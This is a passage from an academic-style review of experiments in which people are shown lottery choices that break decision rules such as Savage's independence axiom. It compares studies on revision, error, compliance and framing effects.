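Breaking a control rule usually means obeying the ordinary one. For example, someone who accepts control transitivity but chooses transitively has a conflict, and she can follow the rule only by making her choices circular. Participants mostly did the sensible thing and dropped the control rule. When they resolved a conflict by changing either the rule or their choices, they kept the rule 79 per cent of the time for ordinary rules and 36 per cent for control rules. If the procedure had pushed people to obey whatever rule they saw, the two figures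 should have been closer.

To check whether the people who accepted control rules were simply more confused than the rest, Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at participants who had accepted both a rule and its opposite. When their lottery choices conflicted with the ordinary rule, these participants changed the choices to fit it in 40 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 23 per cent. For control rules, the figures were 19 and 43 per cent, in the same order.

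This evidence comes from pooling the rules, and it is much weaker for independence, the rule at the centre of the dispute between Savage and Allais. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence again online with 500 college-educated Americans, using the same lottery questions and a simpler screen. Three-quarters accepted independence and one-quarter accepted its control rule. But participants then settled the two kinds of conflict in almost the same way:

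| Online, per cent of conflicts | Conflicts | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 471 | 31 | 24 | 40 |
| Control independence | 216 | 31 | 22 | 41 |

People who had accepted the absurd version changed their lottery choices to fit it as often as others did for the real one. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to less careful answers online, but even in the laboratory the difference between independence and its control rule could have been due to chance. People clearly prefer independence to its opposite when they see the two rules in the abstract. But there is no sign in these figures that they are more willing to revise their own conflicting choices to fit independence than to fit its opposite.

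The online participants also answered ten puzzles that measure cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it. Those with below-average scores changed their lotteries to fit independence in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often, at 27 and 30 per cent. Stanovich and West judge a rule by whether more able people favour the answers that fit it, and by that method this result does not support independence.

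People who changed their choices to fit independence also made their first click sooner than those who dropped the rule, after 28 seconds rather than 41. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest this could reflect a strong preference for the rule. Another possibility is that some people use a rule to settle choices they find difficult. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and reported switching them all to what the rule would pick.

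### The same data, one rule at a time

Bayle and colleagues read 86 papers that cite the study and found that 55 used it to support the general claim that people treat violations as mistakes or will revise them. The team then reran the original analysis, got the same numbers, and checked whether the result held for each rule separately.

They also changed how violations count. The original analysis treated every conflict as a separate piece of evidence, so a participant with many violations counted many times. Bayle and colleagues calculated one figure for each person and each rule that the person had accepted and broken:

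correction rate = (violations before − violations after) / violations before,

where only changes to lottery choices reduce the number of violations. Someone who broke a rule twice and corrected one violation has a rate of one half.

Averaged over all the rules, participants still corrected more violations of ordinary rules than of control rules. When each rule was considered separately, the difference was reliable only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, though it was also reliable for branch independence under the original test. Bayle and colleagues conclude that the data do not support calling violations of the other four rules mistakes.

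That conclusion rests on much better evidence for some rules than for others. Consistency had the study's highest correction rate, 79 per cent, and nobody dropped the rule. But it fails the test because only about 5 per cent of participants accepted its control rule, which left seven conflicts for comparison. Branch independence had eight, and both numbers are too small to show a difference. For independence, the online study had hundreds of conflicts and still found no difference, which is evidence against the original claim.

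Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for their results on independence, and they do not fit together well. The first is that people reject the rule, which fits the experiments that gave participants Savage's arguments. The second is that rules about mixtures are too complicated for people to see that they have broken them, even after an explanation. But people who do not understand a conflict may leave it in place without rejecting the rule. In the laboratory, participants dropped independence in only 16 per cent of conflicts and kept both the rule and their choices in 47 per cent, which looks more like confusion or indifference than rejection.

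### A new sample for irrelevant alternatives

Bayle and colleagues then ran their own experiment in March 2025 with 451 Americans recruited online, registering the analysis in advance. They tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives, because in the original data enough people had accepted and broken both that rule and its control rule. They replaced some of the lotteries because the original tests had compared one choice between two lotteries with several choices among three. A single answer could therefore produce several conflicts, and it was unclear which answer a person ought to change.

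| Irrelevant alternatives | Original laboratory study | New online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the rule | 83% | 78% |
| Accepted the control rule | 12% | 51% |
| Average correction rate, rule | 71% | 21% |
| Average correction rate, control rule | 17% | 7% |

The difference between the rule and its control rule held up in the reanalysis and is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the other results got weaker. Even for this rule, one of the two that passed, people corrected only about a fifth of their violations. Since 78 per cent of participants accepted the rule and 51 per cent accepted the control rule, at least 29 per cent must have accepted both, even though they contradict each other. This suggests that many did not understand the question or did not think about it for long.

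Bayle and colleagues think careless answers online may explain part of the decline, and that the original estimate may have been too high. Carelessness alone doesn't seem to explain it, because when Nielsen and Rehbeck moved their test of the independence rule online, the share of conflicts in which people changed their lotteries fell only from 34 to 31 per cent. The original estimate of 71 per cent came from only 35 people, and the new lotteries may also have made the conflicts harder to see or the choices harder to regret.

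### Letting everyone revise, with reasons to break the rules in view

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original design favoured the rules in three ways. The control rules may have made the ordinary rules look good by comparison. Participants saw the rules as abstract statements, without any reason to break them. And only people who had accepted a rule and then broken it could revise, which left out anyone who had never wanted the rule.

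In November 2022 they tested 349 people, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. They offered four rules, which they called "choice assistants", and no control rules. For each rule, every participant saw all their related lottery choices together, whether or not these broke the rule, and could change anything.

For 237 of the participants, the lotteries shared one random number from 1 to 100, and the display showed what each lottery would pay for every number. This makes it possible to anticipate regret. In one test of dominance, the choice was between these lotteries:

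| | 18 of the numbers | 20 of the numbers | 42 of the numbers | 20 of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Worse lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30, and the better one gives a higher chance of €9 (42 per cent against 38). But someone who picks the better lottery may win nothing and learn that the other would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that disappointment has a reason to choose the worse lottery.

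Herweg and colleagues' version of consistency also differs from the original in requiring people to treat two lotteries alike if they offer the same chances of the same prizes, even if the prizes fall on different numbers. This resembles the rearrangement of tickets that Hagen used against Savage's table.

Without control rules, acceptance was 83 per cent for dominance, 68 for transitivity, 54 for consistency and 40 for branch independence. As in the earlier study, people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not.

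### Mistakes and intentional violations

Herweg and colleagues classified 948 cases, each pairing one person with one rule. They used each person's final answers to separate mistakes from intentional violations.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Never broke the rule | 561 |
| Broke it, then accepted it and followed it (mistake) | 73 |
| Broke it, then did without it and kept breaking it (intentional) | 167 |
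| Other combinations (unclear) | 147 |

(One passage in the paper swaps the numbers of the two middle categories. Its definitions and summary agree with the assignment here.)

Participants initially broke a rule in about 380 cases. Of these, 44 per cent ended as intentional violations, 19 per cent as mistakes, and 37 per cent as neither, for example because the person accepted the rule and kept breaking it. If the unclear cases are left out, about 70 per cent of the remaining 240 violations were intentional.

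The paper reports that 52 per cent of the participants who could be clearly classified violated at least one rule intentionally. Only 107 of the 237 could be classified this way, so the 52 per cent amounts to 55 people, or 23 per cent of all participants. Another 26 broke rules only by mistake, and 26 never broke one.

Everyone was allowed to revise their choices, and reconsidering almost never made people inconsistent. Participants had followed a rule from the start in about 568 cases, and they ended up breaking it in only about 7 of these. Many more consistent people became inconsistent in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, where they read Allais's argument.

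### Leaving out people who never accepted the rule

Herweg and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the cases in which the person had accepted the rule at the start, as in the original study, to see how much their results depended on including everyone. The table shows the percentage of the violations they could classify that were intentional.

| Rule | All participants | Only those who first accepted the rule |
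|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45 | 13 |
| Transitivity | 73 | 43–45 |
| Consistency | 75 | 43–45 |
| Branch independence | 91 | 63 |
| All four | 70 | 33–41 |

The paper gives no total for the last column, but its figures for how many people changed their minds about a rule imply that 49 of the 167 intentional violations and 71 of the 73 mistakes came from people who had accepted the rule at first. Of these 120 violations, 41 per cent were therefore intentional. The percentages for individual rules imply a lower total, about a third. On either figure, most of the classifiable violations by people who had accepted the rule at first were mistakes.

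The exclusion has such a large effect because people rarely changed their view of a rule: their first and last answers about it were the same in 90 per cent of cases. So only two cases in which someone had first turned a rule down ended up in the "mistake" group, which requires accepting the rule at the end. If someone turned a rule down, broke it and changed nothing, Herweg and colleagues counted the violation as intentional, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's method would have left that person out.

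The share of intentional violations therefore depends heavily on how many people accept a rule. It is lowest for dominance, the most accepted of the four rules, rises steadily as acceptance falls, and is highest for branch independence, the least accepted. Turning down a "choice assistant" is also weak evidence of rejecting a rule, because people may prefer to choose for themselves. About 118 of the 167 intentional violations came from people who turned the rule down at the start and never took it up. These people may include some who stood by their choices on reflection, as Allais did, and some who did not bother to reflect.

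The exclusion has the opposite fault because it removes everyone who disliked a rule from the beginning, which would have included Allais himself. Nielsen and Rehbeck ask what people do when they break a rule they wanted to follow, while Herweg and colleagues ask how many of all violations people stand by.

Herweg and colleagues had published the same experiment, with the same 349 participants and headline figures, as discussion papers in June and July 2024, so those papers add no independent evidence. In them, they wrote that their findings also held under Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, but in the 2026 version they wrote that the exclusion significantly shifts the balance towards mistakes.

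### Comparing the three designs

| | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Bayle and colleagues, new sample | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 110 in a laboratory, 500 online | 451 online | 349 in a laboratory |
| Rules | Six (online: independence) | Irrelevant alternatives | Dominance, transitivity, consistency, branch independence |
| Control rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accepted the rules | 82–90% (online: 75%) | 78% | 40–83% (main group of 237) |
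| Who could revise | People who had accepted a rule and broken it | People who had accepted a rule and broken it | Everyone |
| What the revision screen showed | One conflict at a time | One conflict at a time | All choices related to a rule |
| Display of the lotteries | Lists of prizes and chances | Lists of prizes and chances | Prizes matched to the same numbers for 237 people, lists for 112 |
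| Main result | Changed lotteries in 47% of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13% | Corrected 21% of violations, against 7% for the control rule | 70% of classified violations intentional |

Nielsen and Rehbeck's results differ from those of Herweg and colleagues largely because the two studies count different people. On the four rules that both studies tested, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants dropped a rule and kept their lotteries 43 times, and kept the rule and changed their lotteries 136 times. Under Herweg and colleagues' labels, about 24 per cent of these classified violations were intentional. In Herweg and colleagues' own study in Bonn, the figure was 70 per cent for everyone and 33 to 41 per cent for people who had accepted the rule. Well over half of the gap therefore disappears when both studies count only people who had accepted the rule, although the comparison is inexact because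 one study counts conflicts and the other counts combinations of a person and a rule.

The remaining 112 participants in Bonn saw the lotteries as plain lists, with nothing to show which prizes went together. For the three rules other than dominance, between 71 and 87 per cent of their classified violations were intentional, much as in the main group, so making regret visible explains little about these violations. None of these participants chose a dominated lottery, because the lists made the better one obvious. "Violating dominance" therefore meant different things in the two studies. In Ohio, a list misled people about which lottery was better, and in Bonn the main group's display gave people a reason to choose the worse one.

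The absence of control rules could explain why fewer people in Bonn accepted the rules, but nobody has tested this separately. Herweg and colleagues also used different pictures and wording, added qualifications to some rules, and recruited different students. Seeing an absurd rule doesn't always make people reject it, since half of Bayle and colleagues' participants accepted one. An experiment could test the effect of control rules by showing them to a random half of its participants.

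Other differences in the revision stage may also matter. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw each violation separately, with an explanation of how it broke the rule. According to Herweg and colleagues, the screens described the choices as inconsistent with the rule, which could make changing them feel like the correct response. Participants in Bonn saw all their choices about a rule at once, so someone who had broken it repeatedly could take that as a reason to doubt the rule.

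The two studies differ most on branch independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck's single test of it produced 22 conflicts. Participants changed their lotteries in 12 of them, and nobody dropped the rule. In the Bonn study, 58 violations were intentional and 6 were mistakes. Among people who had accepted the rule at the start, intentional violations still outnumbered mistakes, but with fewer than 20 cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither study used Allais's own problems, which involve fortunes and a certain prize, so neither shows whether people who accept this rule in the abstract would keep it in those problems.

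## Telling reflection apart from guesswork, compliance and fatigue

People who change an answer after being shown that their choices were inconsistent may have reconsidered what they want. They may also have guessed both times, followed what they took to be the researcher's lead, misread the screen or hurried to finish. Each cause should produce a different pattern of answers, so a researcher who plans for it can usually detect it.

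### Random error

Suppose a woman has settled preferences that obey the sure-thing principle, and she prefers the safe option in both of Allais's problems. On 20 per cent of choices, her attention slips and she ticks the other option. Her two answers conflict when she errs on exactly one of them, which has a probability of

2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32.

In the other 68 per cent of cases her answers agree, because she made no error (64 per cent) or two (4 per cent). If 1,000 people like her answer both problems twice, and their errors are independent, the results on average are these:

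| First time | People | Consistent the second time | In conflict the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 680 | 462 | 218 |
| In conflict | 320 | 218 | 102 |
| Total | 1,000 | 680 | 320 |

A researcher who reopens only the conflicting pairs sees only the second row. Of those 320 people, 218 (68 per cent) become consistent, and the number of conflicts falls from 320 to 102, although nobody has reflected. If the researcher reopens every pair, the conflict rate stays at 32 per cent, because as many people become inconsistent as become consistent. The new answers also look well considered, because 16 in every 17 of the people who become consistent choose the two safe options they preferred all along. This happens because most people don't slip twice.

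An error rate of 20 per cent is plausible. In the retirement study by Benjamin and colleagues, students who faced the same amounts two to four weeks apart gave the same initial answer 73 per cent of the time. If their preferences had not changed and independent slips caused every mismatch, they erred on about 16 per cent of choices. *Risk aversion and framing effects* (Lévy-Garboua, Maafi and colleagues, 2011) cites a 1994 experiment by Hey and Orme in which only about 75 per cent of people made the same decision when shown the same lotteries again.

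The obvious check is to let people reconsider their consistent answers as well. Benjamin's students kept 98 per cent of their matching pairs consistent, and in the Bonn experiment by Herweg and colleagues, people who had followed a rule from the start almost never broke it later. If they had been choosing afresh with a 20 per cent error rate, about a third of these pairs would have become inconsistent.

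This check is weaker than it looks, because participants could see their earlier answers and may have just left them alone. Breig and Feldman (2019), in *Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions*, designed an experiment that separates this from deliberately keeping an answer. Participants use a slider to trade the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. They complete 25 such tasks, repeat them in a new order, and then reopen 36 of their 50 choices. They see their earlier choice on only half of the revision screens, and nobody tells them that anything is wrong.

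In a pilot with 33 people, the reminder made a revision about 24 percentage points less likely, so much of the stability in confrontation experiments may come from having the old answer on the screen. The pilot also gave some evidence that revisions were better than fresh guesses. Even judged by the attitude to risk that Breig and Feldman estimated from each person's original choices, the revised choices came about one percentage point closer to the best available option. These are rough figures from a small group. The full study appeared in 2024 as *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*.

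Random error would also make the woman in the example as likely to produce the Allais pattern as its reverse. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, an error rate of about 29 per cent would account for the 41 per cent who were inconsistent at first. If everyone had chosen again with the same error rate, 59 per cent of the inconsistent people would have become consistent and 41 per cent of the consistent people inconsistent. The actual figures were 53 and 38 per cent, so the amount of switching alone can't show that anyone weighed an argument. The direction of the switches is the evidence that the arguments mattered, since almost everyone who became inconsistent moved to the Allais pattern rather than its reverse.

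### Indifference and deliberate variation

People can give conflicting answers without making an error. Someone who finds two lotteries equally good can pick one today and the other tomorrow. If a researcher objects, she can make her answers match without being worse off, and the change would look like the correction of a mistake. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024), about half of the participants whose choices fitted standard theory throughout revealed that they were indifferent between at least two lotteries.

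Other people vary their choices on purpose. In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli gave people identical choices, both spaced apart and in immediate succession, and people often chose differently in both cases. Forgetting can't easily explain different answers to the same question asked twice in a row, and Adamo and Coricelli link the variation to deliberate randomising. Someone who randomises on purpose has no settled answer to reveal when shown the conflict, and may not see it as a mistake.

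Researchers can test for indifference by letting people say that two options are equally good, or by seeing whether they will pay a small amount to choose between them. Benjamin's students could say the options were equally good as a reason for leaving a conflict alone, and they did so for a quarter of the conflicts they left alone. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, just under half of the participants preferred having their revised choices count to receiving an extra dollar. The rest may have corrected answers they hardly cared about.

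### Choosing again when nobody has pointed anything out

Practice can make people more consistent even when no one shows them their inconsistent choices. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues tested 240 people at universities in Paris and Rennes with a standard measure of risk aversion, a set of ten choices between a safe lottery paying €2.00 or €1.60 and a risky one paying €3.85 or €0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize rises in steps from 10 to 100 per cent. A consistent person may switch from the safe lottery to the risky one as that chance rises, but should never switch back. In the last choice, where the higher prize is certain, they should take €3.85 over €2.00.

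Each person made the ten choices three or four times, with the rows in a different order or layout. They did not learn what they had won until after the third round. At the stakes above, 31.0 per cent of the first sets of choices were inconsistent, 18.5 per cent of the second and 11.9 per cent of the third. At stakes ten times higher, the figures were 22.2, 13.9 and 5.6 per cent.

Inconsistency therefore fell by more than 60 per cent although nobody had shown participants a conflict. In Benjamin's first session, conflicts fell by about half. The two studies count different things, so one fall can't be subtracted from the other. But if a confrontation experiment has no group that only repeats the questions, researchers may attribute to confrontation a fall that practice would have produced anyway.

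Dohmen and Gerasimou studied this kind of practice. Their 308 participants in Britain and Germany chose from the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, 75 decisions in all, with no feedback. Everyone saw the menus in the same order in the first and last rounds, so menu order can't explain any change between those two rounds. In the last round, 40 per cent of participants made choices consistent with expected utility, nearly twice the share in the first. About a fifth did so across all 75 decisions, allowing for indifference. Violations of independence and several other rules fell steadily from round to round.

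Participants who began inconsistent and learned to be consistent scored higher on cognitive tests than those who did not learn, which suggests that some of them were thinking their choices through. But participants also decided much faster by the end, which could be a sign of fatigue. Someone who tires of comparing lotteries and always takes the safest one will look like an expected utility maximiser, because always avoiding risk is perfectly consistent. The choices alone may not show whether consistency gained through practice comes from clearer preferences or a convenient shortcut.

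Birnbaum and Schmidt (2015) also gave people the same problems over several rounds. In *The Impact of Learning by Thought on Violations of Independence and Coalescing*, they report that violations of both independence and coalescing fell. Coalescing is the rule that splitting one chance of a prize into two smaller chances of the same prize should make no difference. They take the decline as support for expected utility combined with the economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice and good incentives to find out what they are.

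In other experiments, some people also saw the outcomes of their choices. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006), in *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, gave participants fifteen pairs of lotteries built on Allais's common ratio problem. Choices moved towards expected utility among those who received feedback, and so could learn from both thought and experience, but less so among those who could only think. *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* reports a related experiment with 62 participants on how much weight people give to a probability when they choose. Expected utility requires the weight to rise in proportion to the probability. Participants' weights moved towards that pattern when they saw the result of each choice immediately, but not in a comparison treatment.

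Feedback influences choices differently from reflection on a rule. A participant who already knows that a lottery has an 80 per cent chance of winning learns nothing new about it by losing, but the loss may change her next choice. Experience also does not always move choices towards the textbook answer. Cox and Grether (1996) found that some violations disappeared in market-like experiments with competition and feedback, while Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience could also create new ones.

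### Revising within twenty seconds

In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) let people revise a single choice while it was still in front of them. They studied the attraction effect, in which a decoy, like the $7 prize in Nielsen and Rehbeck's lotteries, makes the option it resembles more popular.

Participants in Grenoble had a budget to buy three litres of petrol and kept whatever they did not spend. Each offer gave a quantity and a price, but not the price per litre. The decoy was the same size as one of the offers, the target, but cost more. Participants had 20 seconds on each screen and could click on a different offer at any time. The computer then picked one of the 20 seconds at random, and the offer selected at that second counted. This gave people a reason to choose quickly and to switch if they found a better offer. They saw results only after the practice screens, so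 they couldn't learn from outcomes during the main task.

In the first experiment, with 111 people, the target's lead over its rival reached about 25 percentage points in the early seconds and fell to almost nothing by the end. Some of this drop came from careful participants who made their first choice late, but most came from people revising their choices. Participants typically clicked first after about five seconds and again about four seconds later. A second experiment tested 198 non-students using clearer pictures, and about a third of the peak lead remained at the end.

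Most of the error went away even though nobody told these people they had made one. However, the task had a right answer, the cheapest petrol. When the target and its rival cost the same per litre, the attraction effect did not fade. Revision seems to have helped because there was a better offer to find. In Allais's problems and the disease problem, no calculation shows which option is better, so 20 more seconds might not help.

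People may also fail to notice a conflict. Bascandziev, in *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, found that 575 participants expressed beliefs that contradicted one another and did not spontaneously revise them. Contradictory beliefs are harder to compare than two answers to the same lottery question, but the result suggests that practice alone may not have the same effect as showing people their inconsistencies.

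### Compliance

Suppose a share *c* of people will go along with anything a researcher puts to them, and a share *r* of the rest find a real argument convincing. The share who switch is then

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*r*.

An experiment that offers only a real argument measures *s* but can't separate *c* from *r*. To separate them, it also needs a message that nobody should find convincing, because anyone who follows that message is probably complying.

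Absurd control rules can be used to estimate compliance. Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory participants changed their lottery choices to fit a rule in 47 per cent of conflicts, and to fit a control rule in 20 per cent. If 20 per cent is the compliance rate, *c*, then about a third of the remaining conflicts ended in a change that compliance does not explain. In their online test of independence, both figures were 31 per cent, so by the same estimate compliance explains all the changes. These estimates are rough, because people who accept an absurd rule are probably more confused than average. Experiments with written arguments have lacked a comparable measure, but a researcher could write a poor argument for the reverse of the Allais pattern and count how many people follow it.

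Comparing switching rates between two serious arguments, as Humphrey and Kruse did, is an easier check, but it can't show how much of the switching was due to compliance.

A person who reads only an argument against her own answer can easily infer what the researcher hopes for. Giving everyone the arguments on both sides removes that cue. In Kruse's doctoral thesis, people switched about as often whether they read one argument or both, which is reassuring. But both groups were asked to choose again, so the comparison can't show whether participants took that request itself as a hint.

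Neutral wording avoids telling people that they should change their answers, but singling out particular choices can still hint at it. Humphrey and Kruse told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, but asked them to look again at only two of their 30 choices, which marks those two as special. Also asking about answers that raise no problem, as Benjamin and colleagues did, hides the purpose better.

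When choices affect real payment, people have a financial reason not to switch just to please the researcher, but that reason can be tiny. Humphrey and Kruse paid out one of 32 choices at random, so a person who thought one lottery worth €1 more than the other gave up about 3 cents on average by switching against her own preference. Payment of this size may encourage some care, but switching out of politeness still costs very little. Benjamin's students received the same fee whatever they chose, so switching cost them no money.

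### Misunderstanding and fatigue

Someone may keep the Allais pattern because she doesn't follow the ticket table, rather than because she rejects the rule, as Allais did. To tell these cases apart, researchers can ask factual questions before the revision stage, such as what each option pays if ticket 50 wins and which tickets pay the same under both options. Someone who answers correctly and keeps her choices has at least understood the point about shared outcomes. The questions should not ask whether she agrees with the rule, because that would add to the pressure they are supposed to measure.

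Some tasks already test comprehension. In the experiment by Lévy-Garboua and colleagues, a person who prefers a certain €2.00 to a certain €3.85 has misread something or isn't paying attention. Higher stakes appear to reduce such lapses. Over the first three rounds, 13.9 per cent of sets of choices were inconsistent when people played for high stakes from the start, against 20.4 per cent for low stakes. In their second experiment, Gaudeul and Crosetto added control questions between the instructions and the practice screens to help people understand the task. Humphrey and Kruse let people ask questions but describe no test of whether they understood the arguments, so some of those who kept the Allais pattern may not have followed Savage's argument.

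Tired people take the easiest option, which depends on the layout of the screen. If one click leaves everything as it was, tired people will seem to stand by both answers or to reject the rule. If the screen asks them to pick one of two answers, they will seem to be correcting a mistake. To check for fatigue, a researcher can randomise the order of the revision screens and compare how people respond to the same conflict early and late in the session. Breig and Feldman planned to randomise the order of their four kinds of revision problem. Benjamin's students always worked through direct conflicts before cycles and then repeated both, so any effect of tiredness on the later rounds can't be separated from the effect of practice.

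Participants in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment could decline to choose from a menu, at a small expected cost. They seldom did, and the rate did not rise over the rounds, as it might have if they were getting tired. They declined mainly when the lotteries were complicated or neither was plainly better, which suggests that they did so because the choice was difficult. In Lévy-Garboua and colleagues' sessions, which lasted about an hour and 20 minutes, consistency kept improving up to the third round. Fatigue does not seem to have been a serious problem in either experiment, though explaining many choices is more demanding than choosing between many lotteries.

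### Retests after a delay

There is little evidence on whether reconciled answers last. Humphrey and Kruse cite a comparison from Kruse's thesis, but it varies how many arguments people read, not how long they wait before choosing again. In their own experiment, people chose again straight after reading. Nielsen and Rehbeck, Bayle and colleagues, and Herweg and colleagues also report what people did at the revision stage, with no later session.

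The main exception is the retirement study. When its students returned after two to four weeks, nearly two-thirds of the first session's drop in conflicts remained. This is evidence against the explanation that reopening only the conflicting pairs produces consistency purely by luck. If that were so, the 1,000 people in the example would have 102 conflicts after the reopening, but a fresh test a month later would again produce about 320.

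Practice could still account for the lasting improvement, because the students had answered dozens of similar questions and the study did not retest a comparison group that had answered them without seeing its conflicts. The retest also can't show whether students remembered why they had changed their minds or had only learned to try harder to avoid conflicts.

A more informative retest would bring back three groups: people who had been shown their inconsistent choices, people who had answered the same questions twice without being shown their inconsistencies, and people who had answered only once. All three would answer the old problems and some new ones governed by the same rule. If only the first group followed the rule in the new problems, practice and luck would be poor explanations. Compliance would become a weaker explanation, because nothing in the new problems would remind people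 what the researcher had wanted.

### The checks a sound confrontation needs

| Check | What it helps to rule out | Where researchers have used something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen consistent answers too | Random error | Benjamin and colleagues; Herweg and colleagues |
| Include a group that chooses again without a confrontation | Random error, practice | Jia and colleagues, with an unrelated lesson |
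| Let people say that options are equally good | Indifference | Benjamin and colleagues, as a reason for keeping a conflict |
| Offer a rule or argument that nobody should accept | Compliance | Nielsen and Rehbeck; Bayle and colleagues |
| Show arguments on both sides, in neutral words | Compliance | Kruse |
| Pay for choices, with enough at stake to matter | Compliance, carelessness | Lévy-Garboua and colleagues, who varied the stakes |
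| Test understanding before people revise | Misunderstanding | MacCrimmon, through interviews after the choices |
| Randomise the order of the revision screens | Fatigue | Breig and Feldman, in their plan |
| Retest later, with new problems | Luck, passing compliance | Benjamin and colleagues, with new amounts for some students |

None of these experiments used all nine, and one likely reason is the number of participants needed. Suppose 32 per cent of people who only repeat the questions end up in conflict, and a confrontation would reduce this to 22 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 310 people in each group. Most confrontation experiments have had fewer than 310 people in total, even before dropouts at the retest.

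## Whether the reconciled answer is what the person prefers on reflection

Suppose an experiment passed all nine checks and people still changed their answers. Error, practice, compliance and fatigue would then be poor explanations. It would not follow that the new answers were people's reflective preferences, meaning what they would choose after understanding the options, their descriptions and the arguments on each side. Someone who thinks it does follow is relying on an argument like this:

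1. After the confrontation, the person knows something relevant that she did not know before.
2. She was free to leave the conflict alone.
3. Her new answers agree with each other, and her old ones did not.
4. So her new answers show what she prefers better than her old ones did.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that she already had a preference for her answers to show.

### What the wording told her

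The premise about new information seems to hold in the disease problem. Someone who read only that 200 people would be saved may not have thought about the other 400 until the confrontation. But a confrontation also implies that people should ignore the wording, which often carries information outside the laboratory.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that description invariance depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that rational preferences are complete, so that a person ranks any two options or finds them exactly equal. The second is that neither frame gives people relevant information that the other lacks.

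Sher and McKenzie's evidence on the second assumption starts with how speakers choose their words. In one experiment, each participant had a full cup of water and an empty one, poured water from one to the other, and was then asked to put "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. People asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to pick the one that had started full. In another experiment, people describing a research team's record to a manager were more likely to count its successes if they had read that the team was strong. A listener who hears about successes can therefore reasonably guess that the speaker thinks well of the team.

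Sher and McKenzie call two frames information equivalent when a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. If *C* is any fact that matters to the choice, and *A* and *B* are the frames, this requires

P(*C* | speaker uses *A*) = P(*C* | speaker uses *B*).

Two frames can describe the same fact and still give a person different information. In an invented case, a new treatment has a five-year survival rate of 85 per cent, and a patient thinks it equally likely to be better or worse than the usual one. Doctors say "85 per cent survive" 80 per cent of the time when a treatment is better than usual and 40 per cent of the time when it is worse. Otherwise they say "15 per cent die". The patient should put the chance that the treatment is better at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent, if she hears the first wording, and at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25 per cent, if she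 hears the second. She therefore has good reason to be keener on the treatment under the first wording.

People do seem to draw such inferences. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 paper in which Leong and colleagues found that people valued a basketball player more if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". People who read the first wording also made lower guesses about how well typical players shoot. Another group read both percentages, so the record was not framed either way, along with one of those guesses about typical players. Those given the lower guess valued the player more. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, showed a much smaller effect.

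A patient who trained herself to ignore her doctors' wording would choose more consistently, but she would lose the information that the wording carries. McKenzie and colleagues make a similar point with visual illusions. Most people see two identical drawn tabletops as different shapes because they perceive depth in the drawing, a habit that serves them well with real tables. A man who lost his sight at three and regained it 40 years later did not see the illusion, because he had trouble perceiving depth.

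Defenders of the confrontation can reply that researchers assign the wordings at random. In the invented case, a patient who knew that a coin toss had decided the wording should put the chance at 50 per cent under both. Telling people this gives them information that better justifies an answer that ignores the wording. The reply works only if people learn how the wording was chosen, not just that the two versions are logically equivalent.

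The objection is also weaker for the disease problem than for survival rates or basketball. The disease problem uses the same wording for both programmes, so that wording would have to suggest something that favours one of them, and McKenzie and colleagues know of no established account of what that could be. They also doubt that the "at least 200" reading explains much, because similar framing effects occur with gambles for money, where that reading is implausible. So the premise about new information still holds for the disease problem, at least for people who had overlooked the 400 deaths. It is much less secure when one person tells another about a single treatment, product or record.

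Grüne-Yanoff notes that no one has found a general way to decide what counts as relevant information. Kahneman and Tversky eventually left that judgment to the people making the choice. If people compare two versions of a choice and think the differences justify choosing differently, they have not been inconsistent.

### Whether people want their answers to agree

If the decision is left to participants, it matters that they were free to keep both answers. In 1984 Kahneman and Tversky reported that people are typically puzzled when confronted with their answers to the disease problem. Even after rereading it, they want to be cautious in the version about lives saved and take the risk in the version about lives lost, but they also want to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues point out that no data accompanied this description. In a 1993 paper by Frisch, the share of people who had answered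 the two versions differently but thought they should treat them the same was 69 per cent in one experiment and 47 per cent in another.

McKenzie and colleagues also report three of their own experiments, which they had not yet published in full. In one, people rated how lean ground beef was when it was described as "85% lean", and again when it was described as "15% fat". Their ratings differed in 45 per cent of cases. The researchers then showed them both versions together, said that only the wording differed, and let them change their ratings. Only 15 per cent of participants changed them, mostly to make them match.

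Participants next rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two versions, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average was 4.7, slightly on the unreasonable side, but people whose own ratings had differed averaged 6.4 and the others 3.3. Everyone then read an argument for description invariance, the principle that wording alone should not change a preference, and an argument that wording conveys information. The average reasonableness rating rose to 5.4, and only 2 per cent changed their ratings of the beef.

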